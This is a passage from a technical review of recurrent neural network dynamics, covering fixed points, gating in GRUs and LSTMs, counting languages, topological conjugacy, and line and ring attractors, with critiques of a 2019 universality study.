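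This small network can produce only one rhythm. A trained network can produce many because the constant input moves the fixed point. In a vanilla RNN, the Jacobian at a fixed point is D W, where D is a diagonal matrix of each unit's activation slope. Moving the fixed point changes these slopes, which changes the angle of the eigenvalues. This is consistent with the stacked circles in the trained networks' activity.

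The angle of the eigenvalues corresponded well to the commanded frequency in all the architectures, but averaged over random seeds, each architecture deviated slightly in its own way. Since all the networks produced the right rhythm, a deviation means that the linear approximation at the centre of the orbit does not fully account for the speed along it, and the rest comes from the nonlinearity. The architectures thus seem to share a mechanism but rely on its nonlinear part to different degrees. In contrast, maps based on the topology of the fixed points did not separate the architectures or the activation functions.

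"All the architectures" needs some qualification here because the ReLU LSTMs are missing from this task and the maps leave out gated ReLU networks on every task. Gated ReLU networks make up three of the eight pairings.

### Integrating along a line

On the integration task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found approximate line attractors in every architecture and with both activation functions. This task has no saddles leading to separate memories, so they built the graph by connecting nearest-neighbour fixed points instead, then compared the resulting matrices. A map of the distances between these matrices clustered by activation function but not strongly by architecture. This is the clearest exception to the study's main finding, and activation function also had a large effect on geometry.

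It is not obvious why the activation function matters here, and the graph itself may contribute. Nearest neighbours depend on distances, so this graph is not purely topological. For example, if three points lie on a line at positions 0, 1.0 and 2.1, the middle point's nearest neighbour is the first. Stretching part of the line so that the middle point moves to 1.2 makes the last point its nearest neighbour, which changes the graph but not the line's topology. Some of the clustering by activation function might therefore be a difference in spacing.

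There may also be a real difference between ReLU and tanh networks. ReLU units respond linearly above their threshold, so a ReLU network can have a straight line of fixed points that extends without limit. The response of tanh units curves everywhere except at the centre, so an exact line is harder to build and must end somewhere.

The eigenvalues at these points show how the networks did the adding. Maheswaranathan and colleagues split each Jacobian into modes:

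J = Σ_a λ_a r_a ℓ_aᵀ

Here λ_a is an eigenvalue, r_a is the corresponding direction in the space of states (the right eigenvector), and ℓ_a is the left eigenvector, which determines how much of a displacement enters mode a. Suppose an input of size 1 moves the state by a vector b, and the readout weights are w. After t more steps, the linear approximation gives a change in the output of

Σ_a λ_aᵗ (w · r_a)(ℓ_a · b)

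A perfect integrator keeps this sum at 1 for the rest of the trial. The simplest way to do this is with a single mode whose eigenvalue is 1, where the input enters through the mode's left eigenvector and the readout responds to its right eigenvector. The vanilla networks used this solution, consistent with earlier work by Valerio Mante and colleagues (2013) on a similar task.

The eigenvalue does not need to be exactly 1, because a trial lasts only 30 steps. Over those steps, a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.9 retains 4% of an input, one with 0.99 retains 74%, and one with 0.999 retains 97%. A network can therefore accumulate inputs in any mode whose eigenvalue is close enough to 1, or in several such modes at once.

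The gated networks had many more eigenvalues near 1 than the vanilla networks because of how gates work. To test whether the networks used the corresponding modes, Maheswaranathan and colleagues set the eigenvalues to zero one at a time, starting with the smallest, and recalculated the response to an input of size 1 each time. In the vanilla networks, a single mode was enough to reproduce the response. In the gated networks, the input entered more modes, and the readout added their contributions.

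It is debatable whether this is the same solution. Maheswaranathan and colleagues consider the strategy essentially the same in all the networks and treat the number of modes as a variation on it. That is reasonable for the task as trained, since one mode contributing 1 and ten modes contributing 0.1 each give the same total. But the two networks differ in what they can hold, because with ten eigenvalues near 1 the state can be displaced in ten independent directions without returning quickly. The slow points then form something closer to a ten-dimensional slab than a line.

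The count of modes is also hard to interpret, because the eigenvectors of these Jacobians need not be perpendicular and their contributions can partly cancel. For example, two modes contributing +3 and −2 add up to 1, but removing the first leaves −2 and removing the second leaves +3. The number of modes a network appears to need then depends on the order of removal.

This analysis also examined only one context and only the relevant stream, so it shows how the networks accumulate evidence but not how they select it. The mechanisms Pagan and colleagues described for rats all share a line attractor and differ in how inputs reach it. Two architectures could therefore agree on everything the 2019 study measured in this task and still ignore the irrelevant stream in different ways.

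### Would any network have passed?

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, one referee remarked that the tasks seemed to have only one possible solution strategy, so the result about topology "could be somewhat trivial", and asked whether it could fail on other tasks. Another argued that if there was always one fixed point per condition in the sine and integration tasks, the structure of the task would very likely give every network the same topology, whatever it had learned. This referee added that the key feature of the sine task is the limit cycle, which an analysis of fixed points leaves out, and that the analysis of the integration task assumes a line attractor.

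The objection about the sine task is largely right, and it can be made stronger for most of the tanh networks. In vanilla RNNs, UGRNNs and GRUs, the states always lie in a box with sides from −1 to 1. The update rule maps this box into itself, because a gate only mixes the old state with a candidate that lies in the same box. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one fixed point for every constant input, before and after training. ReLU networks have no such guarantee. For example, the one-unit rule h_t = max(0, 2 h_{t-1} + 1) has no fixed point, since the state keeps growing.

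If each frequency has exactly one fixed point, and that point moves smoothly as the frequency changes, the points form an orderly chain, which leaves hardly any topology to compare. Training does determine that there is only one fixed point, that the state spirals away from it, and that the angle of the spiral corresponds to the commanded frequency. A network could instead have produced the rhythm with long pauses and sudden jumps, and the angle at the fixed point would then be only weakly related to the period. The architectures' agreement on the sine task is therefore informative mainly because their eigenvalues match, and much less because their topology does.

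The objection is weaker for the flip-flop task. A network with a low error almost has to keep eight well-separated memories over trials of 100 steps, and eight attractors are the obvious way to do that. But the task does not dictate the saddles. By Lefschetz's rule, eight attractors need only seven saddles, each with one unstable direction, to bring the total to 1, so the rule alone would allow 15 fixed points instead of 27. It is unclear whether a network with so few could respond correctly to every pulse, but the agreement between architectures is at least not automatic. Even the attractors are not strictly necessary, since some of the penalised networks in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* moved among the corners of a cube without them. So the first referee was probably wrong to suspect that only one strategy exists, though right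 that ordinary training tends to find just one.

The meta-review asked Maheswaranathan and colleagues to take the referees' reports into account, and the published version answers some of the smaller questions. An appendix shows the final errors of all the networks, as a referee had asked, and the plot of oscillation frequencies includes the standard error across random seeds. The text also states that each input frequency had a single fixed point. The introduction presents the three tasks as examples of basic elements of neural computation, which explains why the researchers chose them but does not show that the tasks allow more than one strategy.

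Two larger objections remain open. The paper has no task on which networks could reasonably be expected to adopt different strategies. It also compares the limit cycles only by showing that their orbits look alike, even though its abstract lists limit cycles among the features that often appear universal. The discussion claims only "hints of universality", but later papers have tended to cite the abstract's stronger claim. *Discovering alternative solutions*, for instance, uses the result to argue that changing the architecture is a poor way of finding new dynamical solutions, but three tasks with one dominant strategy each are rather weak evidence for that.

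One referee asked whether a gated network that started training from a vanilla network's solution would stay there or move away. Such a start is possible because a vanilla network is a special case of a gated one, but answering the question would have needed a new experiment. If the network stayed, the extra modes in the gated integrators would result from where training usually starts, whereas if it moved away, something about the gates themselves would be leading training to the high-dimensional solution.

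## What do gates change in a network's dynamics?

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that gated and vanilla networks differed clearly in how many eigenvalues they had near 1, but much less in how their fixed points were arranged. This pattern can arise because a UGRNN or GRU uses a single gate to set both how much of its old state a unit keeps and how much of the candidate state it takes in, so the two shares always add up to 1. This coupling also limits how far these networks can count. LSTMs avoid that limit because they have separate gates for keeping and adding.

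### The update gate slows the state and leaves the fixed points in place

The UGRNN has three equations:

h_t = g · h_{t-1} + (1 − g) · c

c = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)

g = σ(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g)

The dots denote entry-by-entry multiplication of vectors, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) is the S-shaped function that keeps each gate between 0 and 1. The 2019 study adds one more constant inside the gate. If that constant were 1 and the other terms inside the gate were 0, every gate would start at 0.73.

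The candidate c is exactly the update rule of a vanilla RNN. Suppose the input is constant and h is a fixed point. Then h = g · h + (1 − g) · c(h), which rearranges to

(1 − g) · (h − c(h)) = 0

Since σ is always less than 1, we can divide the fixed-point equation by 1 − g, which removes the gate and leaves h = c(h). A UGRNN therefore has the same fixed points as the vanilla network with the same W, U and b, whatever values its gates take.

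The gate does affect how the state moves near those points. Differentiating the update rule gives

J = D_g + (I − D_g) J_c + D_{h−c} J_g

where D_g and D_{h−c} are diagonal matrices holding the gate values and the entries of h − c, and J_c and J_g are the Jacobians of the candidate and the gates. At a fixed point h − c is zero, so the last term vanishes. If all units also share one gate value g, an eigenvalue λ of the candidate becomes

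g + (1 − g) λ

so each eigenvalue moves in a straight line towards 1 and covers a fraction g of the distance.

When the candidate is the one-bit network tanh(2h), holding the gate at 0.9 slows the dynamics but leaves the fixed points at 0 and about ±0.96. At the outer two, the slope rises from 0.17 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.92. The time a small disturbance there takes to shrink to 37% of its size, −1/ln(slope), therefore rises from about 0.6 steps to 11.5. At zero, the border between the two memories, the slope falls from 2 to 1.1, so a nearby state takes about seven steps instead of one to double its distance from the border. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), a review, similarly describes the LSTM's forget gate as a leak rate that the network learns from data.

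With a gate fixed at 0.9, this network would fail as a memory, because a pulse of +1 would move a stored −0.96 only to −0.78, and the state would then fall back toward −0.96. Trained gates can avoid this because they depend on the input and can drop when a pulse arrives.

Gates can also change stability. If the candidate has an eigenvalue of −1.5, a small displacement flips sides at every step and grows by half. With a gate of 0.5, the eigenvalue becomes −0.25 and the displacement shrinks by three quarters per step. A shared gate close enough to 1 stabilises any eigenvalue whose real part is below 1, but no shared gate stabilises the others. The saddles of the idealised flip-flop network have an eigenvalue of 2 in each unstable direction, so a shared gate cannot stabilise them. Because the network's three units are unconnected, all 27 fixed points keep their unstable directions for any gate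 values, and a displaced state still ends up at the same corners with the same probabilities.

Update gates that differ between units can also change which fixed points are stable, though they never change where the fixed points are or how many there are. Consider two units with the candidates tanh(1.4 h₁ − h₂) and tanh(0.8 h₁). Without gates, the fixed point at the origin is stable, with eigenvalues of size 0.89, and it stays stable with both gates at 0.5. With the first gate at 0.5 and the second at 0.95, the size rises to 1.08 and the origin becomes unstable. The first unit excites itself and the second restrains it, but the second unit's gate makes it respond too slowly to keep the origin stable.

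Gating slows the rotation in the rhythm network from the sine task. The candidate rotates the state by 18 degrees per step and stretches it by 5%. With a gate of 0.9, the rotation near the fixed point falls to 1.9 degrees per step, and a cycle takes about 194 steps instead of 20. With a gate above about 0.974, the state spirals inwards and the rhythm stops. To get back to 18 degrees at a gate of 0.9, the candidate would need an eigenvalue of size 3.4 at an angle of 73 degrees. The networks agree on the angle because of the task, but if the gates in the trained networks were well above zero, a gated and a vanilla network that produced the same rhythm must have learned quite different candidates.

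The derivation also covers only exact fixed points, not slow ones. A state moves by (1 − g)(c − h) per step, which is small if h is close to c or if the gate is close to 1. With tanh candidates and gates of 0.999, no unit can move by more than 0.002 per step, or 0.06 over a 30-step trial. Every state is a slow point for that task, even if the candidate has no line of fixed points.

This probably explains much of the difference on the integration task. A vanilla unit with the candidate tanh(wh) has an eigenvalue of w at zero, so training must set w between 0.99 and 1.01 to keep the eigenvalue in that range. With a gate of 0.99, any w between 0 and 2 keeps the eigenvalue in the same range. A gated network can therefore have many eigenvalues near 1 without precise adjustment.

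The derivation shows how two networks can have the same topology and very different timescales. It compares a gated network with a vanilla one that has the same candidate weights. In practice each architecture learns its own weights, so the derivation does not show that separately trained networks must have matching fixed points. It also does not explain why training so often produces networks with the same topology but very different timescales. The gates affect training as well.

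During training, the error signal passes backwards through the same Jacobians. Over ten steps near a stored memory, the one-bit network shrinks that signal to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of its size, and the version with a gate of 0.9 shrinks it to 0.42. *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2026) shows that the number of training sequences needed to detect a dependency across a given lag scales as the signal strength at that lag to the power −κ. With Gaussian noise, κ is 2, so halving the signal quadruples the data required. With the heavier-tailed noise common in training, κ is larger, and at κ = 3 halving the signal requires eight times as much data. A vanilla network may therefore be able to represent some solutions that it cannot learn through training.

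### Reset gates and separate gates

The GRU's second gate, the reset gate r, acts inside the candidate:

c = f(W (r · h_{t-1}) + U x_t + b)

The update gate drops out of the fixed-point equation as before, but the reset gate does not. In the one-bit example, a constant reset gate turns the equation into h = tanh(2rh). At r = 0.9 the memories move from ±0.96 to ±0.93. At r = 0.5 or below they merge with the point at zero, and the network can no longer store the bit. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, also find that the update gate does not influence the fixed points but strongly affects the response to disturbances around them, while the reset gate can change the whole landscape.

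In an LSTM the argument fails at the first step. Its memory cell m follows

m_t = g_f · m_{t-1} + g_i · c

and the ordinary state is g_o · tanh(m_t), from which the network computes the next candidate and gates. The forget gate g_f and the input gate g_i no longer have to add up to 1, so a fixed point satisfies

m = g_i · c / (1 − g_f)

and depends on both gates. For example, let the candidate be tanh(2s), where s is the ordinary state, and hold the output gate at 1 and the forget gate at 0.9. With an input gate of 0.1 the two memories sit at m = ±0.89. Raising the input gate to 0.5 moves them to ±4.82, and lowering it to 0.03 leaves only the fixed point at zero. If the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, every value of m is a fixed point. The gate equations therefore do not explain why the LSTMs in the 2019 study had much the same fixed points as the other architectures. Training must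 have found compatible settings.

### Which arrangements a small GRU can have

The reset gate gives a GRU more possible arrangements of fixed points. Jordan, Sokół and Park (2019), in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, catalogued these arrangements for very small networks. They replaced the discrete steps with a continuous flow and removed the input. They ignored the update gate, arguing that it changes only the speed of the flow in this setting. That is true for a single unit, or when all units share one gate, but not in general, since the two-unit example with unequal gates also loses its stability in continuous time.

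A single GRU unit can have one, two or three fixed points, where two is the borderline case between the others. For two units, Jordan and colleagues list 36 arrangements with more than one fixed point. The largest has eleven: five stable points, five saddles and one point that repels in every direction. This fits the counting rule for fixed points, under which the number of stable points minus saddles plus repelling points equals one. Two unconnected one-bit units have nine fixed points and can store four memories, while two GRU units that interact through their reset gates can store five. The researchers found the arrangements by hand, so the list may be incomplete.

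The researchers never found an exact line or ring of fixed points. When they trained two-unit GRUs to predict 29 steps of simulated systems, the networks reproduced an oscillator and approximated a line attractor with a short stretch of slow points. For a ring attractor, the networks learned only a few separate fixed points, and the error fell as the number of units increased from 2 to 16.

In another experiment, a two-unit GRU had to classify sequences of ten numbers by the first three, which were either all +1 or all −1, while the other seven were noise. When the noise had a variance of 1, the network stored the class in one of two attractors. At a variance of 2.5, it used a limit cycle and made almost no errors on the test sequences. Jordan and colleagues expect only the two-attractor solution to work on sequences of any length. These results come from individual networks, but they show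 that one architecture can solve the same task with topologically different dynamics.

### Slow modes without fine-tuning

Another line of theory studies very large networks with random weights, roughly as they are when training starts. Can and colleagues calculated where the eigenvalues of the Jacobian lie in such networks. If the recurrent weights have standard deviation a/√N, where N is the number of units, the eigenvalues for a GRU resting at zero fill a disc centred on z with radius (1 − z)ra, where z and r are the values of the update and reset gates. This is the result of applying the formula g + (1 − g)λ, with g = z, to eigenvalues λ that fill a disc of radius ra centred on zero.

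A GRU's resting state is stable if z + (1 − z) r a < 1, which simplifies to r a < 1, so the update gate z doesn't affect its stability. For an LSTM the condition is g_f + g_o g_i a < 1. When all gates are at 0.5, the resting state of both networks becomes unstable at a = 2. If a bias raises the GRU's update gate or the LSTM's forget gate to 0.73, the GRU's threshold stays at 2, but the LSTM's falls to about 1.08. The LSTM's forget gate can change the threshold because it is separate from the input gate.

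As the weights inside the update gate grow, each unit's gate acts like a switch, with a value close to either 0 or 1. Units with a gate of 1 hold their values, and each contributes an eigenvalue of 1. In a network of 1,000 units with half of the gates at each extreme, about 500 eigenvalues are at 1. *Emergence of robust memory manifolds* (2021) finds a matching count in a related model, where a gate value of 1 means no gating. In that model, the number of slow modes is roughly the number of units times one minus the average gate value.

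Switch-like gates also weaken the unstable directions. Under suitable conditions, the largest eigenvalue approaches 1 exponentially fast as the gates sharpen, so a fixed point that used to repel moves to the border between stable and unstable. This marginal stability lets a network act as an integrator, holding a displacement for a long time. *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab, 2020) studied it in a continuous-time relative of the GRU. In the simplest case, the network can be marginally stable when the gain of its activation function is anywhere between 2 and about 6.2. Without gates, such integrators have typically needed precisely chosen weights or special symmetries.

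In a simulation with fairly sharp gates, Krishnamurthy and colleagues applied an input for ten times the response time of a single neuron. If the input pointed along a slow direction, the network added it up and kept a trace of it long after the input stopped. Traces of inputs in other directions faded quickly. Even along a slow direction, the state eventually drifts away because gates of finite sharpness leave it slightly unstable.

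A network also needs to erase what it holds, and gates can do this in two ways. Briefly switching off the gate on the units' outputs lets the state decay to zero. A brief positive input to the update gates can instead push the network into chaotic activity, which scrambles the stored values.

In one range of settings, the number of unstable fixed points in a network with an output gate grows exponentially with the number of units, yet the activity still settles at zero after a short transient. A comparison based on fixed points would therefore make such a network look very complicated, although its behaviour is very simple.

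All of this theory concerns untrained networks. It makes it plausible that the gated integrators in the 2019 study started with many eigenvalues near 1, and that removing them would have done little to reduce the training loss.

### Counting: a solution that some architectures lack

In the cases so far, a gated and a vanilla network could in principle share a solution, even where training gives them different ones. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) identified a task where they cannot. The network reads a string of letters and must accept it only if it consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. This set of strings is written aⁿbⁿ.

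An LSTM can use one memory cell to check whether a run of a's is followed by equally many b's. With the forget and input gates both at 1, a candidate of +1 for each a and −1 for each b makes the cell count up and then down, ending at zero if the numbers match. The state of a tanh GRU always lies between −1 and 1, so it could count at most 200 letters in steps of 0.01, and smaller steps eventually disappear in rounding errors. Weiss and colleagues note that an LSTM whose input gate equals one minus its forget gate can no longer count in a single cell. The same constraint keeps the fixed points of a UGRNN in place.

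A tanh GRU also cannot have the topology of the ideal LSTM counter, whatever its weights. During a long run of a's, the input is constant and the ideal counter grows by 1 at every step, so it has no fixed point. A tanh GRU has at least one fixed point for any constant input, by Brouwer's theorem.

The two groups differ in whether the state has an upper bound, not in whether the network has gates. Weiss and colleagues point out that a vanilla network with rectifier units can count by using one unit for increments and another for decrements. A GRU with a rectifier candidate can also count. With a gate of 0.5 and the candidate max(0, h + 2), each step adds 1 to any positive state.

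An LSTM on a real computer also has a limit on how high it can count, because in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to a number stops having any effect at 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) makes the claim of unbounded counting precise by allowing the number of bits per unit to grow with the logarithm of the string's length and by letting the weights grow until every gate is exactly 0 or 1. Under these conditions, the paper proves that tanh vanilla networks and GRUs recognise exactly the regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, while LSTMs recognise strictly more.

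Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, extended this by ranking architectures by memory. In the same limit, an LSTM's memory grows with the logarithm of the input length, while a GRU's stays constant. They also proved that the quasi-recurrent network (QRNN), a simplified LSTM whose gates see only the most recent inputs, can count but cannot use its count to control its gates. It can recognise aⁿbⁿ only if its readout has at least two layers, whereas an LSTM needs one. Merrill cautions that these theorems describe an idealisation, because real networks can learn strategies that the limit excludes.

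The gap is weaker in trained networks. Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units on aⁿbⁿ and on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which adds an equal number of c's. The last two columns give accuracy on 1,000 test strings, many of which break the pattern slightly.

| Language | Longest n in training | LSTM | GRU | LSTM accuracy | GRU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 100 | Correct up to n = 256 | Accepts one b too many beyond n = 38 | 100% | 87.0% |
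| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 50 | Correct up to n = 100 | Accepts 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's | 98.6% | 86.9% |

The LSTMs had cells that clearly counted, but not perfectly. A cell that adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b is off by a whole letter after about 100 of each. The GRUs had no clear counting units and made mistakes even within the training range.

Later work has raised doubts about whether trained LSTMs learn to count. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (2023) reviews experiments in which LSTMs failed at lengths under 1,000, and *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) points out that one earlier claim of learned counting rested on sequences of at most 100 symbols. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024), however, LSTMs trained on strings of 2 to 40 symbols kept their accuracy on lengths from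 41 to 500. They did so even when the researchers trained only the final classifier, so this result is weak evidence that the recurrent weights have learned to count.

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built by hand an LSTM with three hidden units that handled aⁿbⁿ correctly for every n they tested, up to 1,500. The best network they trained made its first error at n = 73, just past the longest validation string (n = 71). More training would probably not have helped, because the hand-built network was not an optimum of the training objective, with or without the usual penalties on large weights. It became one when they penalised the number of bits needed to write the weights down, but that objective is not smooth enough for gradient descent.

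So an LSTM can implement an exact counter but a tanh GRU cannot, and ordinary training does not produce one in either. The two can still behave alike on sequences of limited length. *Learning Transductions and Alignments with RNN Seq2seq Models* (2023), which trained networks to turn one string into another, reports that GRUs may learn to count in a similar way to LSTMs on a copying task. The integration task of the 2019 study lasted only 30 steps, so a tanh state could easily represent every running total, and the study could not have detected this difference between the architectures.

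## Do matching fixed points mean matching dynamics?

Two networks can have the same fixed points but move between them at very different speeds, as the effect of the update gate shows. Comparing fixed points therefore misses part of a network's dynamics. Topological conjugacy is a stricter standard that covers every trajectory.

### Topological conjugacy

Let F be the update rule of network A and G the update rule of network B, both with the input held constant. The networks are topologically conjugate if some map φ from the states of A to the states of B is continuous, has a continuous inverse, and satisfies

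φ(F(h)) = G(φ(h))

for every state h. We can run A for one step and translate the result into a state of B, or translate first and run B for one step, and we end up in the same place. Repeating the argument step by step shows that φ carries each trajectory of A onto a trajectory of B.

For example, the one-bit network h_t = tanh(2 h_{t-1}) is conjugate to the network u_t = 2 tanh(u_{t-1}) under the map φ(h) = 2h. Both sides of the conjugacy equation equal 2 tanh(2h).

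A conjugacy takes fixed points to fixed points, attractors to attractors, and 20-step cycles to 20-step cycles, but it need not preserve how fast a state approaches a fixed point. A gate fixed at 0.9 slows the one-bit network's return to its memories, yet on the range between the two memories the gated and ungated versions are still conjugate, because φ can stretch the space near each memory to compensate. If φ and its inverse must also be smooth, the eigenvalues at matching fixed points have to be equal, and the two versions no longer match. Whether a gated network has "the same dynamics" as an ungated one can therefore depend on whether we require φ and its inverse to be smooth.

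### A cycle that the fixed points do not reveal

Matching fixed points are necessary but not sufficient for two networks to be conjugate. This matters for the sine task because the 2019 study's fixed-point graphs for that task contain only one unstable point per frequency.

In the two-unit rhythm network h_t = tanh(W h_{t-1}), the matrix W rotates the state and stretches it by 5% per step. Removing the tanh gives the linear network h_t = W h_{t-1}. Both networks have a single fixed point, at the origin, with the same Jacobian, so their fixed-point graphs and eigenvalues are identical. The tanh network settles into a loop around the origin. In the linear network, a state that starts 0.01 from the origin is 1.3 away after 100 steps and about 170 away after 200. The two networks are not conjugate, because a conjugacy would map the loop to a loop in the linear network, which has none.

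A trained tanh network cannot spiral outwards forever, because its states are bounded. If its only fixed point is unstable, most states keep moving but need not repeat. With enough units, their motion can be chaotic or combine two frequencies whose ratio is irrational.

The fixed point does not determine the period either. Suppose that each step changes the state's distance r from the fixed point to r(1.05 − 0.05r²) and rotates the state by 18 + 12r² degrees. Near the fixed point the state rotates by 18 degrees per step, which suggests a period of 20 steps. But the loop is at r = 1, where the state rotates by 30 degrees per step and completes a circle in 12 steps.

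The networks in the 2019 study must have had suitable loops, but we know this from their outputs and not from the fixed-point graphs.

Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed the loop itself in a 100-unit network trained on the sine task. They started from the unstable fixed point. The states that leave it along its two unstable directions form a curved two-dimensional surface, which attracts the rest of the network's activity. They fitted polynomials to the shape of the surface and to the motion on it, which reduced the network to two equations in two variables. These equations have a single attracting loop. At a commanded frequency of 1.9 cycles per second, the reduced model oscillated at 1.92 and the full network at 1.91. Another version, with the input as a variable, described how the loop changes with the commanded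 frequency.

This result comes from one network, so it does not show that different architectures have matching dynamics. One could use the same approach to check, by fitting two-variable models to a vanilla network, a GRU and an LSTM and comparing the loops.

### Why a line attractor breaks

The integration task raises a different difficulty, because an exact line attractor almost never survives a change of weights. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate this with two units that inhibit each other. Writing w for the strength of the inhibition, the network is

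dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − w x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − w x₁)

These equations run in continuous time, so an eigenvalue of 0 means that a displacement persists. The equivalent in a network that runs in discrete steps is an eigenvalue of 1. At w = 1, every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and no negative entry is a fixed point. The eigenvalues are 0 along this line and −2 across it, so a network pushed off the line returns to it quickly and then stays where it lands.

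At w = 0.99, the difference between x₁ and x₂ shrinks by about 1% per unit of time, and the only fixed point is a stable one in the middle. At w = 1.01, the difference grows by about 1% per unit of time, the middle point becomes a saddle, and the two ends of the line become attractors. The same happens at 0.999999 and 1.000001, only more slowly.

A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change leaves it conjugate to the original. A line attractor is not structurally stable because an eigenvalue has to be exactly 0 at every point along the line, and almost any change moves it away from 0. Training adjusts weights in small, noisy steps, so it will almost certainly not produce an exact line attractor.

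The damage can go unnoticed during a task. Each rule in the table below stores a number between −1 and 1 in a single state h and differs from perfect storage by at most 0.001 per step.

| Update rule without input | Fixed points between −1 and 1 | Largest error after 100 steps | Largest error after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| h (perfect storage) | All states | 0 | 0 |
| 0.999h | One, stable | 0.095 | 1.0 |
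| h − 0.001 sin(10πh) | 21, of which 11 are stable | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| h + 0.001 | None | 0.1 | 10 |

No two of these rules are conjugate, since they have different numbers of fixed points. Over 100 steps, none can move the memory by more than 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, so training on trials of that length does little to favor one rule over another. Over 10,000 steps they behave quite differently. The rule with 21 fixed points is second only to perfect storage, because each memory drifts only as far as the nearest stable point.

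### The slow ring

Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem by Neil Fenichel to explain why the broken versions stay so similar. The theorem applies to sets of fixed points that form a closed, bounded shape and attract nearby states. If a change to the system is small enough, a shape of the same kind survives close to the old one. The new shape still attracts nearby states, and states on it stay on it (except perhaps at an edge), but they may now drift slowly along it. The researchers call the surviving shape a slow manifold.

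They also prove a converse. If a network has an attracting slow manifold on which the state never moves faster than η, some change of size at most η turns the manifold into an exact continuous attractor. η also limits how fast the network forgets, because the average memory error after a time t is at most t × η.

A ring of fixed points, which can store an angle, has few ways to break. It typically leaves either stable points and saddles that alternate around the ring, or a limit cycle that runs around it. In one test, random changes to the weights of a six-neuron model of how fruit flies track their heading broke the ring into between 2 and 12 fixed points. Over a range of sizes, the number of fixed points depended only on the direction of the weight change.

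They then trained networks to see which versions training produces. One task was to add up an angular velocity over 256 steps and report the resulting angle. Another was to remember a target on a circle for 50 to 400 steps. They trained ten networks of each type and size, using vanilla networks with three activation functions, GRUs and LSTMs, and added noise to the states during training.

To find the slow manifold, they ran each trained network without noise for 16 times the length of a trial and kept the states where it moved at less than a thousandth of the trajectory's top speed. They fitted a closed curve to these states and marked a fixed point wherever the direction of drift along the curve reversed.

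Across vanilla networks, GRUs and LSTMs, the solutions had a slow ring. It usually contained alternating stable points and saddles, whose number varied considerably between networks. A less common solution was a doughnut-shaped surface on which the state circled quickly around a slowly changing angle. Comparing fixed-point graphs that must have equal numbers of points would have excluded many of these networks, as the 2019 study excluded its exceptions.

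The number of fixed points mattered once the delay became long. On a ring with eight evenly spaced stable points and saddles halfway between them, every stored angle eventually slides to the nearest stable point, so the error is at most 22.5 degrees and averages about 11. With four stable points, both figures double. In the trained networks, the average long-run error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. On a limit cycle, the memory can end up as much as 180 degrees off. But at the trained length of 256 steps, the speed along the ring limited the error, and networks with different numbers of fixed points could perform equally well.

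The shared ring is less surprising than it may seem, because a network that remembers any angle needs a different state for each angle, and these states form a closed curve if they change smoothly with the angle. The analysis also fitted a closed curve to states whose outputs lay close to the target circle, so it could hardly have found another shape. The informative results are that motion along the curve was slow and that nearby states returned to it, and noise during training encourages both.

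Ságodi and colleagues list four conditions under which a memory must lie near a continuous attractor: a smooth correspondence between states and memories, slow drift, robustness to noise in the state, and robustness to noise in the dynamics. The coordinated transients that Qian and Pehlevan found under a strong penalty on activity probably do not meet these conditions, because the state that represents a memory keeps changing.

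Gated networks are a harder case for the theory, which requires the pull towards the manifold to be much faster than the drift along it. The gated integrators in the 2019 study had many eigenvalues near 1, so many displacements would have faded slowly. Ságodi and colleagues show a clear gap between the slowest eigenvalue and the rest for two example networks. A ring-shaped plot is not enough to tell whether most gated integrators have such a gap, especially when trained without noise.

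### Fixed points or slow manifolds?

Marraffa and colleagues also reduced two networks that store or accumulate information, and in both cases they replaced the usual description with a slow manifold. One was the 100-unit network that Mante and colleagues had trained to report whether the relevant one of two input streams was positive or negative. Mante and colleagues had described its slow points as a line attractor. With the sensory input off, the reduced model has a stable fixed point, and the slow points lie along a single slow curve leading into it.

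With a constant sensory input, the curve has two stable points, one for each choice, and an unstable point between them. Changing the input moves the unstable point along the curve, which changes the range of starting states that lead to each choice. At one strength, the input pushed the state towards the wrong choice, but the network still chose correctly because its state stayed on the correct side of the unstable point.

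This affects how we should read the 2019 result on integration, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues set the noisy streams to zero when they searched for fixed points. In the network of Mante and colleagues, the fixed points at zero input are arranged differently from those that produce the decision. The networks in the 2019 study had to report a running total instead of a choice, so they may behave differently under input, but we can't determine this from a match at zero input.

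The other network had 256 units and had learned many tasks, including remembering an angle. The structure that earlier researchers had called a ring attractor was a loop with one stable point and one unstable point, joined by two slow paths. Without further input, the network would eventually settle at the stable point and lose the angle, whatever it was. Marraffa and colleagues suggest that loops of this kind are the common mechanism in networks trained on short-term memory. The experiments by Ságodi and colleagues support a weaker version, in which networks share the loop but differ in the number of fixed points on it.

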